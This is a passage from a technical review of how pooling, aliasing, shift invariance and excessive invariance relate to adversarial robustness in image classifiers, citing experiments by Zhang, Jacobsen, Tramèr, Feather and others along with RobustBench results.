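Azulay and Weiss found that training on randomly placed crops had taught the networks to ignore small shifts only in images that resemble the training photographs. Nearly all the Tibetan terriers in ImageNet, for example, appear in centered close-ups. A small shift almost never changed the predicted label for test images with very similar neighbors in the training set, but it changed the label nearly 30% of the time for the least typical images. Much of the invariance in these networks therefore comes from the training data rather than from pooling.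 Consistency scores, such as those Singla and colleagues report for ResNets, thus describe a network only on the kind of image used to measure them.

### Blurring before subsampling

The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur a signal before sampling it. Zhang put a blur between the two steps of maximum pooling, and did the same for strided convolutions. In the example, a blur with weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 turns the two outputs into 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. They still differ, but by less, and both now average 0.75.

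The table shows ImageNet results for a wider blur, with weights in the ratio 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. Consistency here is how often the network gives the same label to two randomly shifted copies of an image.

| Network | Consistency | With blur | Accuracy | With blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.2% | 82.5% | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| VGG16 | 88.5% | 90.2% | 71.6% | 72.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 85.1% | 88.3% | 69.7% | 71.4% |
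| ResNet-50 | 89.2% | 91.3% | 76.2% | 77.0% |

Blurring raised invariance and either raised accuracy or left it unchanged, whereas a strict trade-off would predict lower accuracy because blurring discards fine detail. The exception was a VGG network that Zhang trained on randomly shifted CIFAR-10 images, where the widest blur raised consistency from 96.6% to 98.8% but lowered accuracy on shifted images from 93.8% to 93.2%. When Zhang let training adjust the blur, consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3% while accuracy held. The loss does not directly reward invariance, so training can reduce it even in a network that starts with it.

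Blurring is only a partial remedy. When Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks on small images with a black background, a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15% of the time. They attribute this to the nonlinear steps that follow the blur. For example, blurring a single 1 in a row of zeros with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and keeping every second value gives 0, 4, 4, 0, or 1, 6, 1, 0 if the 1 moves by one place. Both add up to 8, as the theorem guarantees. But if the next layer subtracts 5 from each value and applies a ReLU, the first sum becomes 0 and the second becomes 1. Maximum pooling has the same weakness even before the stride. *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks* (2022) points out that taking a maximum is itself nonlinear and can introduce aliasing, and therefore uses one blur for the maximum and another for the stride.

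Exact invariance is possible, though. Azulay and Weiss trained two networks similar to AlexNet on CIFAR-10, one with subsampling and one without. Both reached about 80% accuracy, and the one without subsampling was perfectly invariant to shifts. Removing subsampling takes too much computation for large images, however. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) keeps the stride but selects which set of positions to keep based on the responses, so the choice moves with the image. In Zhang's example, always keeping the set with the larger values gives 1, 1, 1, 1 for both signals, without blurring.

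Blur seems to help mainly by limiting the loss of shift invariance that strides cause. In *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021), adding blur to a CIFAR-10 network that had no subsampling greatly reduced its invariance.

### Networks with and without pooling layers

Pooling layers may not be necessary for invariance either. Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues tested this with variants of VGG in *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs* (2018). On CIFAR-10 they compared max pooling, average pooling, two kinds of strided convolution and keeping one value from each 2-by-2 block. They warped images by randomly moving control points up to 2 pixels on CIFAR-10 and up to 10 on ImageNet, then measured how far each layer's features moved relative to the typical distance between the features of two different images.

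Before training, the networks with pooling were more stable to warps than those without. Training made the first kind less stable and the second more stable, until both had nearly the same pattern of stability across layers. Ruderman and colleagues concluded that pooling provides too much stability at the start and training has to undo some of it.

The networks without pooling layers got their stability from smooth filters, in which neighboring weights are similar. A filter whose weights are all equal averages its inputs, so a convolutional layer can learn to pool. Networks with smoother random filters were more stable before training, and tasks with stronger warps within each class led to smoother filters.

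In *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training*, Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022) found the same smoothing in layers 2 to 6 of a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10. They also found a second kind of learned pooling, across channels. If one filter is a rotated copy of another, the sum of their responses is less sensitive to that rotation. To separate the two kinds, they randomly rewired the connections between channels and left each filter's weights unchanged. The rewired networks kept only part of their stability to warps (measured relative to noise), so both kinds of pooling contribute.

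These results complicate any test that compares the robustness of networks with and without pooling layers, because after training both may pool their features to a similar degree. The networks may still behave differently, since Ruderman and colleagues measured the average effect of random warps, and two networks can match on that average but differ on one-pixel shifts or the worst possible warp.

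### Stability to warps and sensitivity to noise

A different set of measurements seems to support the trade-off. Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, compared how much a network's output changes under two random perturbations of the same Euclidean length. One is a smooth warp that moves pixels by about one position, and the other is noise. Their measure is

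R = (typical squared change under warps) / (typical squared change under noise).

R was close to 1 in untrained networks. Training lowered it to between 0.01 and 0.1 in modern networks, but not in a small fully connected one. Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, R and test error had a correlation of 0.97 on logarithmic scales. The error was roughly 0.2√R, so an R of 0.1 corresponds to an error of about 6%, and an R of 0.01 to about 2%.

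R can fall because a network becomes less sensitive to warps or more sensitive to noise. Petrini and colleagues found that sensitivity to noise always rose as they added training data, while sensitivity to warps rose in some cases and fell in others. More accurate networks were also more sensitive to noise, but this correlation alone does not show that becoming tolerant of warps made them fragile.

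Petrini and colleagues interpret the correlation differently. An accurate classifier's output has to change steeply between classes, since images from different classes can be close together. A network that ignores warps can use a few examples to learn where these steep changes belong, then apply them to every warped version of those examples. On this account, the sensitivity to noise comes from drawing the boundary accurately, not from pooling discarding evidence. We can't tell from the correlation which account is right, because the 15 architectures also differ in depth, size and much else.

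Tomasini and colleagues came closer to identifying a cause by using a task in which they could follow the pooling exactly. Each image contains two bright pixels on an empty background, and the label depends on whether they are within a certain distance of each other. Networks trained on this task learned nearly uniform filters, so most layers simply pooled. According to the theory, which their measurements support, doubling a layer's pooling width roughly doubles its sensitivity to noise. It also divides the sensitivity to warps by four in networks without strides and by two in networks with them.

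The noise builds up because of the ReLU. Suppose each of 100 positions has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Averaging the raw values reduces the noise to 0.01, since positive and negative values mostly cancel. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the average rises by about 0.04. A bright pixel with a value of 1 adds only 0.01 to the average.

In this task pooling does cause sensitivity to noise, through the same dilution that made average pooling fragile on the dots. This supports explanation (a), that pooling discards the evidence that separated the classes widely. But the task consists of isolated bright pixels, where averaging dilutes the signal most. Tomasini and colleagues also note that they studied typical perturbations rather than the worst ones.

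### Aliasing and adversarial attacks

Aliasing could also contribute to fragility directly. An attacker could add fine detail that a stride turns into a false coarse pattern, which later layers might treat as evidence of another class. Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, cite their earlier finding that adversarially robust networks have less aliasing than ordinary ones. This correlation alone does not show that aliasing causes fragility, since adversarial training might reduce aliasing as a side effect.

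To test the link, they built a pooling layer that removes all aliasing from subsampling. It computes the Fourier transform of each feature map, deletes every frequency too high for the new resolution and transforms the rest back. They put it into a ResNet-18 and trained the network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. Accuracy rose from 7.2% to 10.0% under PGD with a limit of 1/255, and from 6.7% to 11.3% under PGD with a Euclidean limit of 0.5. Clean accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point.

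So aliasing in the subsampling layers accounts for only a small part of the fragility. Grabinski and colleagues also concluded that removing it isn't enough. Even the small gain may have another source, because the new layer removes fine detail as well as the aliasing that detail would have caused. Still, better sampling did not make the network more fragile, which is what explanation (c) predicts.

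The effect was much larger when they combined the layer with adversarial training that uses a single FGSM step. This training is fast but often fails abruptly through catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to withstand the one-step attack but has no defense against stronger ones. After such training, their ordinary ResNet-18 scored 90.4% under FGSM and 0% under AutoAttack. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for that network and a larger one.

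| Subsampling | ResNet-18 | Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary, with training stopped early | 3.8% | 28.5% |
| Zhang's blur | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Wavelet pooling | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| FrequencyLowCut | 36.7% | 38.4% |

This intervention was tested with a strong attack and produced a large gain, but it shows that the layer keeps one-step training from failing, not that aliasing makes networks fragile. In the larger network, stopping training early recovered about three quarters of the gain with ordinary, aliased subsampling. Zhang's blur also reduces aliasing, but it gave no protection. Grabinski and colleagues argue that blurring leaves some aliasing behind, but if aliasing were the main cause of fragility, removing much of it should help at least a little. A more informative test would compare the same layers under multi-step adversarial training, which is far less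 prone to this failure.

*Beware of Aliases* (Agnihotri, Grabinski and colleagues, 2024) used a PGD attack on several networks that sharpen blurred photographs, and the attack made them produce visible grid-like patterns. These patterns became much weaker when the network had two paths, one with only low frequencies and no aliasing, and one that preserves the fine detail. One of the networks that still produced them used FrequencyLowCut pooling. Aliasing can therefore matter under attack, but these networks output images, so the result does not measure the distance between classes.

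Singla and colleagues found AlexNet to be both the least consistent and the most robust of their ImageNet networks, but it differed from the others in many ways. Zhang's blurred AlexNet would allow a better test of whether shift invariance itself reduces robustness, because it is over four points more consistent than the original and equally accurate. If invariance makes networks fragile, the blurred version should be easier to fool. Zhang attacked networks only with shifts, which blurring naturally made less effective, but the trained networks are public and anyone could run AutoAttack on them. Azulay and Weiss's two CIFAR-10 networks, one with subsampling and one without, would make an even better comparison.

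### Average and maximum pooling under noise and under attack

The kind of pooling also affects how networks handle noise. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* replaced the max pooling near the start of a ResNet-50 with average pooling and trained both versions on five sets of photographs. Average pooling improved accuracy on all five when the test images had added Gaussian noise, from 27.3% to 43.1% on aircraft and from 42.2% to 51.2% on cars, but only from 26.1% to 26.8% on birds.

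Average pooling also limits the worst-case change more than max pooling does. Over a window of four responses, a perturbation can change the average by at most half its Euclidean length, but it can change the maximum by its full length. As with the dots, though, pooling also changes the difference between the classes. Suppose one class has four responses of 0, the other has one or more responses of 1, and the threshold is halfway between the two pooled values. The table gives the length of the smallest perturbation of the responses that causes an error.

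| Responses in the second class | Average pooling | Maximum pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Average pooling is twice as robust when the pattern fills the window and half as robust when it occupies one position. The bound is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to determine which kind of pooling is safer.

Experiments with noise can't establish how well a network resists adversarial attacks either. The ordinarily trained ResNet-18 that Grabinski and colleagues tested kept 74.4% accuracy on images with noise, blur and other common corruptions, but only 7.2% under a PGD attack at 1/255. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 3,072 values has a length of about 5.5, but it moves the image by only about 0.1 in any particular direction. An attack with a length of 0.5 moves the image five times as far in the direction that most changes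 the network's output. Linear classifiers would still rank in the same order on noise and on attacks, because robustness to both depends on the score gap divided by the length of the weight vector. Deep networks may not, because their output can change sharply in places that an attacker finds by following the gradient but random noise almost always misses.

*Pool Me Wisely* (Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues, 2025) analyzes pooling in transformers, which divide an image into patches and pool the patches' features at the end. The paper bounds the probability that two similar inputs have clearly different features after pooling. With n patches, the bound is proportional to 1/√n for average pooling, √n for sum pooling, and √n or less for maximum pooling. For an image of 14 by 14 patches, the bound for the sum is 196 times the bound for the average, but the sum itself is 196 times the average,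 and a readout can cancel that factor without changing the robust radius.

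## Networks that ignore changes they should notice

A small adversarial perturbation works because the network reacts to a change it should ignore. Networks also make the opposite error, keeping the same output when an image changes enough that people see a different object. Maximum pooling makes this error on a small scale when it gives one bar and two bars the same value. Jacobsen and colleagues found that trained networks make it with whole photographs, and argued in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that it is a major cause of adversarial examples.

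### Two descriptions of the same mistake

Suppose a network correctly classifies an image x, and x* is an altered version of x. The network gives x the label f(x), and people would give it the label o(x). In a perturbation-based adversarial example, f(x*) differs from f(x) although o(x*) = o(x). In an invariance-based adversarial example, o(x*) differs from o(x) although the network's output is the same for both images. Jacobsen and colleagues use "output" to mean the label, the full list of class scores or the responses of an inner layer.

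If only the label has to match, the same image can be both kinds of adversarial example. Suppose people see a cat in an altered photograph but the network labels it a dog. The network reacted to a change it should have ignored if the original showed a cat, but ignored a change it should have noticed if the original showed a dog. With no limit on the size of the change, excessive invariance causes adversarial vulnerability almost by definition, but it is less clear whether it also makes networks vulnerable to small perturbations.

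### Combining two pictures in an invertible network

Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that can run backward to find out what a classifier ignores. Most of its layers split their values into two halves, a and b, and replace a with a + g(b), where g is a learned function. The layer keeps b, so subtracting g(b) recovers a. The network's output has as many values as the image, or 150,528 for a color image of 224 by 224 pixels. The class scores are 1,000 of these values, and the other 149,528 do not affect the decision. The network's error on ImageNet was 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for a ResNet-18 and 24.7% for a ResNet-50.

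They then combined the class scores of one picture with the unused values of another and ran the network backward. The resulting image looks like the second picture but has exactly the class probabilities of the first. They could use this method to give an image with almost any content almost any set of class scores.

The second picture supplies over 99% of the values, so we should expect it to dominate the image. Any classifier that reduces 150,528 numbers to 1,000 must also give many different images the same scores. But many of those images turned out to be fairly natural pictures of other objects, when they could all have been meaningless noise.

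Ordinary networks have the same weakness. Jacobsen and colleagues adjusted images over 3,000 steps until a ResNet-152 gave them nearly the same class scores as an unrelated image.

The failure doesn't require pooling either. They trained a fully connected invertible network to tell whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 10, both in 100 dimensions. It made no errors on 100,000 test points, yet they could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's answer. For example, a classifier could fail this way by ignoring one of the 100 coordinates. A single coordinate almost never accounts for much of a random point's distance from the center, so ignoring it causes practically no test errors. But increasing only that coordinate can move a point to the outer sphere without changing the classifier's output.

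Pooling may contribute on ImageNet, where the class scores were the lowest-frequency components of the final feature maps. Using only these components is similar to global average pooling, which keeps only the average of each map. But the network was invertible, so no layer had destroyed the remaining information.

### Why training leaves evidence unused

On MNIST, a separate classifier that received only the unused values had an error of 0.34%, slightly lower than the 0.39% for the class scores. The unused values were therefore enough on their own to identify almost every digit.

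Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this to the cross-entropy loss. Mutual information, I, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For a label y, class scores s and unused values u,

I(y; s, u) = I(y; s) + I(y; u | s).

Training with cross-entropy increases only the first term. Once the class scores identify the class of every training image, the loss is close to zero, even if the scores depend on a single reliable clue rather than all the evidence.

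The proposed remedy adds a second classifier, trained to identify the class from the unused values, and trains the network to make that classifier fail. This moves evidence about the class into the class scores. Another loss term encourages the class scores and the unused values to be independent. On MNIST, the second classifier's error rose from 0.34% to 27.7%, while the error of the class scores stayed about the same. Guessing would give an error of about 90%, so the unused values still contained a lot of information about the class. After this training, combining the class scores of one digit with the unused values of another changed the digit's style but not which digit it was.

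They also tested the remedy on a version of MNIST with an extra clue in each training image. The position of a single added pixel revealed the digit in one set, and the background texture revealed it in the other. At test time they removed the pixel or assigned the textures at random. All the networks had training errors below 1% but high test errors.

| Network and loss | Error without the pixel | Error with random textures |
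|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible, cross-entropy | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible, with the remedy | 34.7% | 60.0% |

### When ignoring evidence shrinks the robust radius

Removing one pixel is a small perturbation, with a Euclidean length of at most 1. So in this experiment, excessive invariance did make the networks fragile in the usual sense. Their decisions depended on one pixel and very little on the shape of the digit.

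The effect depends on which evidence the network ignores. Suppose two classes differ by 1 in a single pixel and by 8 in the shape of the digit, and these differences are at right angles. The best linear classifier that uses both has a robust radius of √(1² + 8²)/2, or about 4.03. One that ignores the pixel has a radius of 4, which is less than 1% smaller, while one that ignores the shape has a radius of 0.5, which is about 88% smaller.

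*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a classifier can make both kinds of error because it ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates. The spheres now have radii of 1 and 1.3. An attacker can move a point along the outer sphere until the classifier assigns it to the inner one, or move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the classifier's answer.

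But this blind spot barely changes the robust radius. The classifier typically measures a length of 0.990 for inner points and 1.287 for outer points. With a threshold midway between them, the shortest perturbation that changes its output is about 0.149, compared with 0.150 for a perfect classifier. Moving a typical inner point to the outer sphere through the ignored coordinates alone requires a perturbation of about 0.70.

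The same paper gives a general reason why a network's sensitivity and invariance can change independently. A linear map's sensitivity depends on the direction it stretches most, and its invariance depends on the directions it stretches least or not at all.

The single-pixel experiment therefore supports the title's causal claim, but only for a clue that the researchers planted. They tested their remedy on MNIST and its variants but not against norm-bounded attacks, so we don't know whether reducing excessive invariance would make a network more robust to ordinary adversarial perturbations.

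### Changing a digit within the norm bound

Making a network robust to small perturbations can cause excessive invariance. A simple defense on MNIST turns every pixel with brightness below 0.5 black and every other pixel white. Most pixels are close to 0 or 1, so a perturbation of 0.3 rarely affects the result. But the defense also erases a gray stroke with a brightness of 0.45, so the classifier's output stays the same even when the stroke visibly turns a 1 into a 4.

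Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for such changes within the size limits that researchers use to measure robustness. Without a limit, any naturally misclassified digit would count as a successful attack.

They started with a test digit and searched the training images of other digits for a close match, allowing small rotations, shifts, shears and changes in size. For the maximum norm, they moved each pixel's value toward the match by at most 0.3 or 0.4. In another version, designed to change as few pixels as possible, they divided the differences between the two images into clusters, tried different combinations of clusters, and used a generative model to identify which results looked like real digits.

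Forty people then classified the images. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. Attacks succeeded on 21 of 100 images with a limit of 0.3 and on 37 of 100 with a limit of 0.4. The version that changes few pixels succeeded on 55 of 100 and changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. When one of the researchers edited digits by hand with a limit of 0.4, 88% of the attempts succeeded.

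The table compares each network's ordinary robust accuracy with how often it agreed with people on the successful images. ABS classifies an image by how well a learned model of each digit can reproduce it, and Binary ABS first turns the pixels black or white.

| Network | Robust accuracy, 0.3 | Agreement, 0.3 | Robust accuracy, 0.4 | Agreement, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
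| ABS | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
| Binary ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |

Part of this result follows by definition, because a network that keeps its label under every change up to 0.3 must also keep it when such a change turns a 3 into a 5. The experiment adds the finding that changes within that limit can make people see a different digit. The samples are also small, since 33% agreement at 0.3 amounts to about seven images.

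The results at 0.4 are less inevitable, because the adversarially trained network is hardly robust to changes of that size. It still agrees with people much less often than the ordinary network does. Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks with limits from 0 to 0.4, and agreement with people fell as the limit rose.

Even a mathematical guarantee doesn't prevent this error. One defense came with a proof that at least 87% of test images keep their correct label under any change up to 0.4. On the 100 images that Tramèr and colleagues had altered automatically within that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched people's only 63% of the time. On the 50 images altered by hand, they matched 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the network's label stays the same, even when it should change.

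Such a network can still score well on MNIST because the test digits are clean and centered, and few resemble the altered ones. The number of bright pixels, for instance, helps identify an 8 in MNIST even under perturbations of 0.4, but people don't recognize an 8 that way.

When Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to adversarial training, the networks agreed with people more often, though still less often than an ordinary network did. Training for geometric invariance thus made the networks less likely to ignore changes of digit.

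In other tasks, training for invariance can make networks ignore changes they should notice. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (2026) took networks that solve graph problems and trained them to ignore changes that don't affect the answer. It then tested these and ordinary networks on 1,000 pairs of graphs with different answers. In 179 to 354 pairs, depending on the model and training run, the ordinary network responded to the change and the invariance-trained one didn't. The reverse happened in 6 to 16 pairs.

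### Why a norm ball forces a choice

Suppose a handwritten 8 is at a distance of 3 from an image that people read as a 3, and at a distance of 5 from a shifted copy that people still read as an 8. A network that labels everything within a distance of 4 of the original as an 8 mislabels the image of a 3. If the network is guaranteed to keep the label only within a distance of 2, it may mislabel the shifted copy. Any radius large enough to include the shifted copy also includes the image of a 3.

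Tramèr and colleagues describe this as a misalignment between the norm and human perception. The misalignment limits what a norm ball can guarantee, but a classifier could still get both images right, as people do. A better measure of distance would remove the conflict, but they prove that finding one is as hard as solving the classification task. If images of the same class were always closer together than images of different classes, a classifier could label each new image by comparing it with one example of every class.

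The same misalignment occurs in photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change of Euclidean length 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry using a change of length 22, although random noise of these lengths is practically invisible.

However, these changes are roughly twenty times as long as the perturbations that typically fool ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 32/255, four times the usual limit, turn one CIFAR-10 class into another. So in most photographs, a network could become much more robust than ordinary networks before it had to ignore a real change of class. Small objects are an exception, because hiding or replacing them takes a smaller change.

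### Model metamers

Jacobsen and colleagues made each image by combining two chosen pictures. Their images show that a network can confuse different objects, but they don't show what it usually treats as the same. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, started from random noise instead. They adjusted the noise over 24,000 steps until a network's responses at a chosen layer nearly matched its responses to a photograph. Later layers depend only on those responses, so their responses nearly match too, and the network gives both images the same label. The adjusted noise image is called a model metamer, after the term for physically different stimuli that look identical to people.

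About 20 people in each experiment saw photographs and metamers for 300 milliseconds each and assigned each image to one of 16 categories. They easily recognized metamers from early layers. Their accuracy on metamers from the last layers was close to chance for all ten standard networks, and many of these images looked like noise. The networks' responses to the metamers closely matched their responses to the photographs, so a failure to find matching images doesn't explain the result.

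Networks trained without class labels, which learn to give similar features to different crops of one photograph, were also excessively invariant. Training networks to predict labels with cross-entropy therefore can't be the only cause, although it may be the main one in the networks that Jacobsen and colleagues studied.

Pooling alone can also produce metamers. When Oyallon and colleagues rebuilt images from widely pooled scattering features, the results were blurred or rearranged but had almost the same features as the originals. Feather and colleagues report similar results for HMAX and trained networks.

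In trained networks, however, much of the invariance seems to come from the learned weights. Other networks, including some with the same architecture, generally couldn't recognize the late-layer metamers of an ordinary ResNet-50. If the shared pooling were mainly responsible, networks with the same architecture should have recognized one another's metamers. Across all the networks and layers, people tended to recognize the metamers that other networks recognized.

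Lukas, Mueller and colleagues used this finding to make more recognizable metamers in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025). They matched an image to four convolutional networks, switching networks every ten steps, so that it could differ from the original only in ways that all four ignore. Other networks recognized about 42% of the resulting late-layer metamers, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments. The method didn't work for a group of ordinary vision transformers. Lukas and colleagues tested recognition only with networks, not people.

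### Metamers and adversarial robustness

Adversarial attacks test whether a network gives the same label to images that look the same to people. Metamers test the converse, whether people see the same object in images that the network treats as the same. A network can pass either test and fail the other.

People also have metamers, and Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) measured them directly in *MAME*. They altered photographs along directions taken from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and adjusted the size of each change until participants could barely detect it. People were less sensitive to changes in the network's early features than to changes in its late ones, so the early layers respond to differences that people miss. Feather and colleagues found the reverse in late layers, which don't respond to some differences that people can see. Kamao and colleagues tested whether two images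 looked identical, which is a stricter test than naming the object.

Adversarial training made metamers more recognizable in Feather and colleagues' experiments, but not as recognizable as photographs. Across 26 visual networks, robustness correlated with the recognizability of late-layer metamers at 0.73. Most of that correlation came from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

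Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, studied large perturbations that leave the label unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the attack altered images by a Euclidean length of about 16, or 74 brightness steps per value if spread evenly. The attacked network still gave every image its original label, while a second network recognized only 48.5% of them. Adversarial training didn't reduce the attack's success, and Borji found no correlation between resistance to this attack and resistance to small perturbations. But the attack almost always succeeded, so resistance to it varied very little, which would make any correlation hard to detect. In a pilot test, five people also recognized the images less well than the attacked network did.

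Feather and colleagues compared two modified versions of AlexNet, one changed to reduce aliasing and the other given the noisy V1 front end from VOneNet. The two were about equally robust, and both were more robust than the original AlexNet. But people recognized the metamers of the version with less aliasing much more often, mainly at intermediate layers. Two networks can therefore be similarly robust and still differ greatly in what they ignore.

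The version with less aliasing was also harder to attack than the original. This is evidence against the idea that invariance to shifts makes networks fragile, because reducing aliasing should make a network's labels more stable when an image shifts.

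## The same architecture under ordinary and robust training

Comparing networks that pool differently rarely isolates the effect of pooling, because they also tend to learn different filters. With adversarial training, researchers can instead keep an architecture's strides and pooling layers fixed and change only how the network learns. If pooling alone made a network fragile, the network would stay fragile however it was trained.

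Ordinary training looks for weights that minimize the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training instead minimizes the average of

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y),

which is the highest loss that any permitted perturbation δ can cause for an image x with label y. Finding this maximum exactly is impractical, so training approximates it, on CIFAR-10 usually with ten steps of PGD. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that this makes each training step about nine times as expensive.

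The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for three pairs of networks from *RobustBench*. WideResNet-28-10 is a wide residual network with 28 layers.

| Dataset and attack size | Network | Training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | Adversarial | 92.2% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | WideResNet-28-10 | Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% |
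| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | WideResNet-28-10 | Adversarial | 95.2% | 83.7% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.5% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 64.0% | 35.0% |

Both networks in each pair subsample in the same places and average their last feature maps over the whole image. Under attack, the ordinarily trained network misclassifies every image, while the robustly trained one still classifies between a third and five sixths of them correctly. Pooling alone is therefore not enough to make a network as fragile as ordinary ones are.

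Besides changing the loss, the best CIFAR-10 recipes add millions of generated training images and often replace the ReLU with a smoother function. But these additions can't account for most of the difference, because *RobustBench* also lists a WideResNet-34-20 from 2020, trained without extra data, that reaches 53.4% robust accuracy at 8/255.

Robust training usually lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 184 robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture. The robust networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean images in the CIFAR-10 track at 8/255, and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. The Euclidean pair in the table is an exception, perhaps because of the generated images.

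### How high robust accuracy can go

Pooling could still limit how robust a network can become. The best CIFAR-10 entry in *RobustBench*, a WideResNet-94-16 from Bartoldson and colleagues, has 73.7% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best ImageNet entry, a large transformer called Swin-L, has 59.7% at 4/255. Bunzel found no model newer than 2024 on the leaderboard, so both entries are fairly old. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.3% for a Swin-L, but on only 1,000 images. *RobustBench* lists what appears to be the same network at 59.6%.

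Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how much more computation could improve robust accuracy by training WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated images and fitting curves to the results. The curves level off near 90%. People would not score 100% either, because in a small test about 10% of the attacked images no longer fit their original label.

These networks all pool in much the same way, so the plateau is also a rough estimate of how robust a network with that kind of pooling can be. If pooling erased much of the information that robust classification needs, the curve should level off well below human performance, but it levels off close to it. This is weak evidence because it depends on a long extrapolation. The best network took about 10²¹ operations to train, and reaching human performance is estimated to take about 10³⁰.

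A comparison on ImageNet also suggests that convolution reduces robustness only slightly. After similar adversarial training, ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network, reaches 58.5% robust accuracy in *RobustBench*, while Swin-L, a transformer of almost the same size, reaches 59.6%. The comparison is weaker evidence about pooling, because Swin-L also merges neighboring patches and averages its features at the end.

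### What robust training changes

In 2020, Haohan Wang and colleagues reported that adversarially trained convolutional networks have smoother filters than ordinary ones. Ruderman and colleagues had found that smooth filters act much like pooling, since they average neighboring values. Robust training thus seems to make the early layers pool more, whereas we would expect it to make them pool less if local pooling were the main source of fragility.

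The networks' errors also suggest that adversarial training makes them depend on coarser patterns. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy fog, an ordinary network in *RobustBench* scored 74.4%, while three adversarially trained ones scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog mostly changes the coarse, low-frequency content of an image and lowers its contrast. However, adversarial training improves average accuracy across all the common corruptions.

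Adversarial training may reduce shift invariance. In Kamath and colleagues' experiments, stronger adversarial training made predicted labels less stable when images were shifted. This fits a trade-off between invariance and robustness, but lower accuracy on clean images could also explain the result.

Robust networks don't necessarily classify images as people do. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to search for pictures that two robust networks confidently assigned to different classes. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The four networks used to make the pictures each agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be about 50%, since the two networks in a pair always disagreed, but no network did clearly better than the others. In a fairer comparison, 17 robust networks that had played no part in making the pictures agreed with people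 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

### Stretching by successive layers

If the same pooling is compatible with both fragility and considerable robustness, something else must explain most of the difference. Szegedy and colleagues proposed one candidate in 2013, when they reported adversarial examples. They treated the network as a chain of operations and bounded the factor by which each one can increase the distance between two inputs (recounted in *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026). For AlexNet, the bounds on single layers ranged from about 3 to 11, and multiplying them gives a bound of roughly 800,000 for all eight layers.

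A bound this large allows a tiny perturbation to change the scores completely, but it doesn't prove that one will, because such products usually overestimate the stretching by a lot.

This account competes with the idea that lost evidence causes fragility, because pooling over separate windows never increases the distance between two inputs. It is compatible with explanation (b), in which later layers amplify the differences that pooling has shrunk. We can't determine from bounds alone whether the layers would increase distances less if the network pooled less.

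### Predictive but fragile features

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that ordinary networks rely on patterns that really predict the class, even though a small perturbation can reverse them. They called these non-robust features. The million weak pixels in Tramèr and Boneh's example are non-robust features.

Their main experiment tested whether adversarial perturbations contain such patterns:

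1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, they picked a target class at random and used PGD to find a small perturbation that made the network favor that class.
3. They relabeled the perturbed image as the target class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat".
4. They trained a new network from scratch on these images and labels, in the ordinary way.
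5. They tested it on the original test images with their correct labels.

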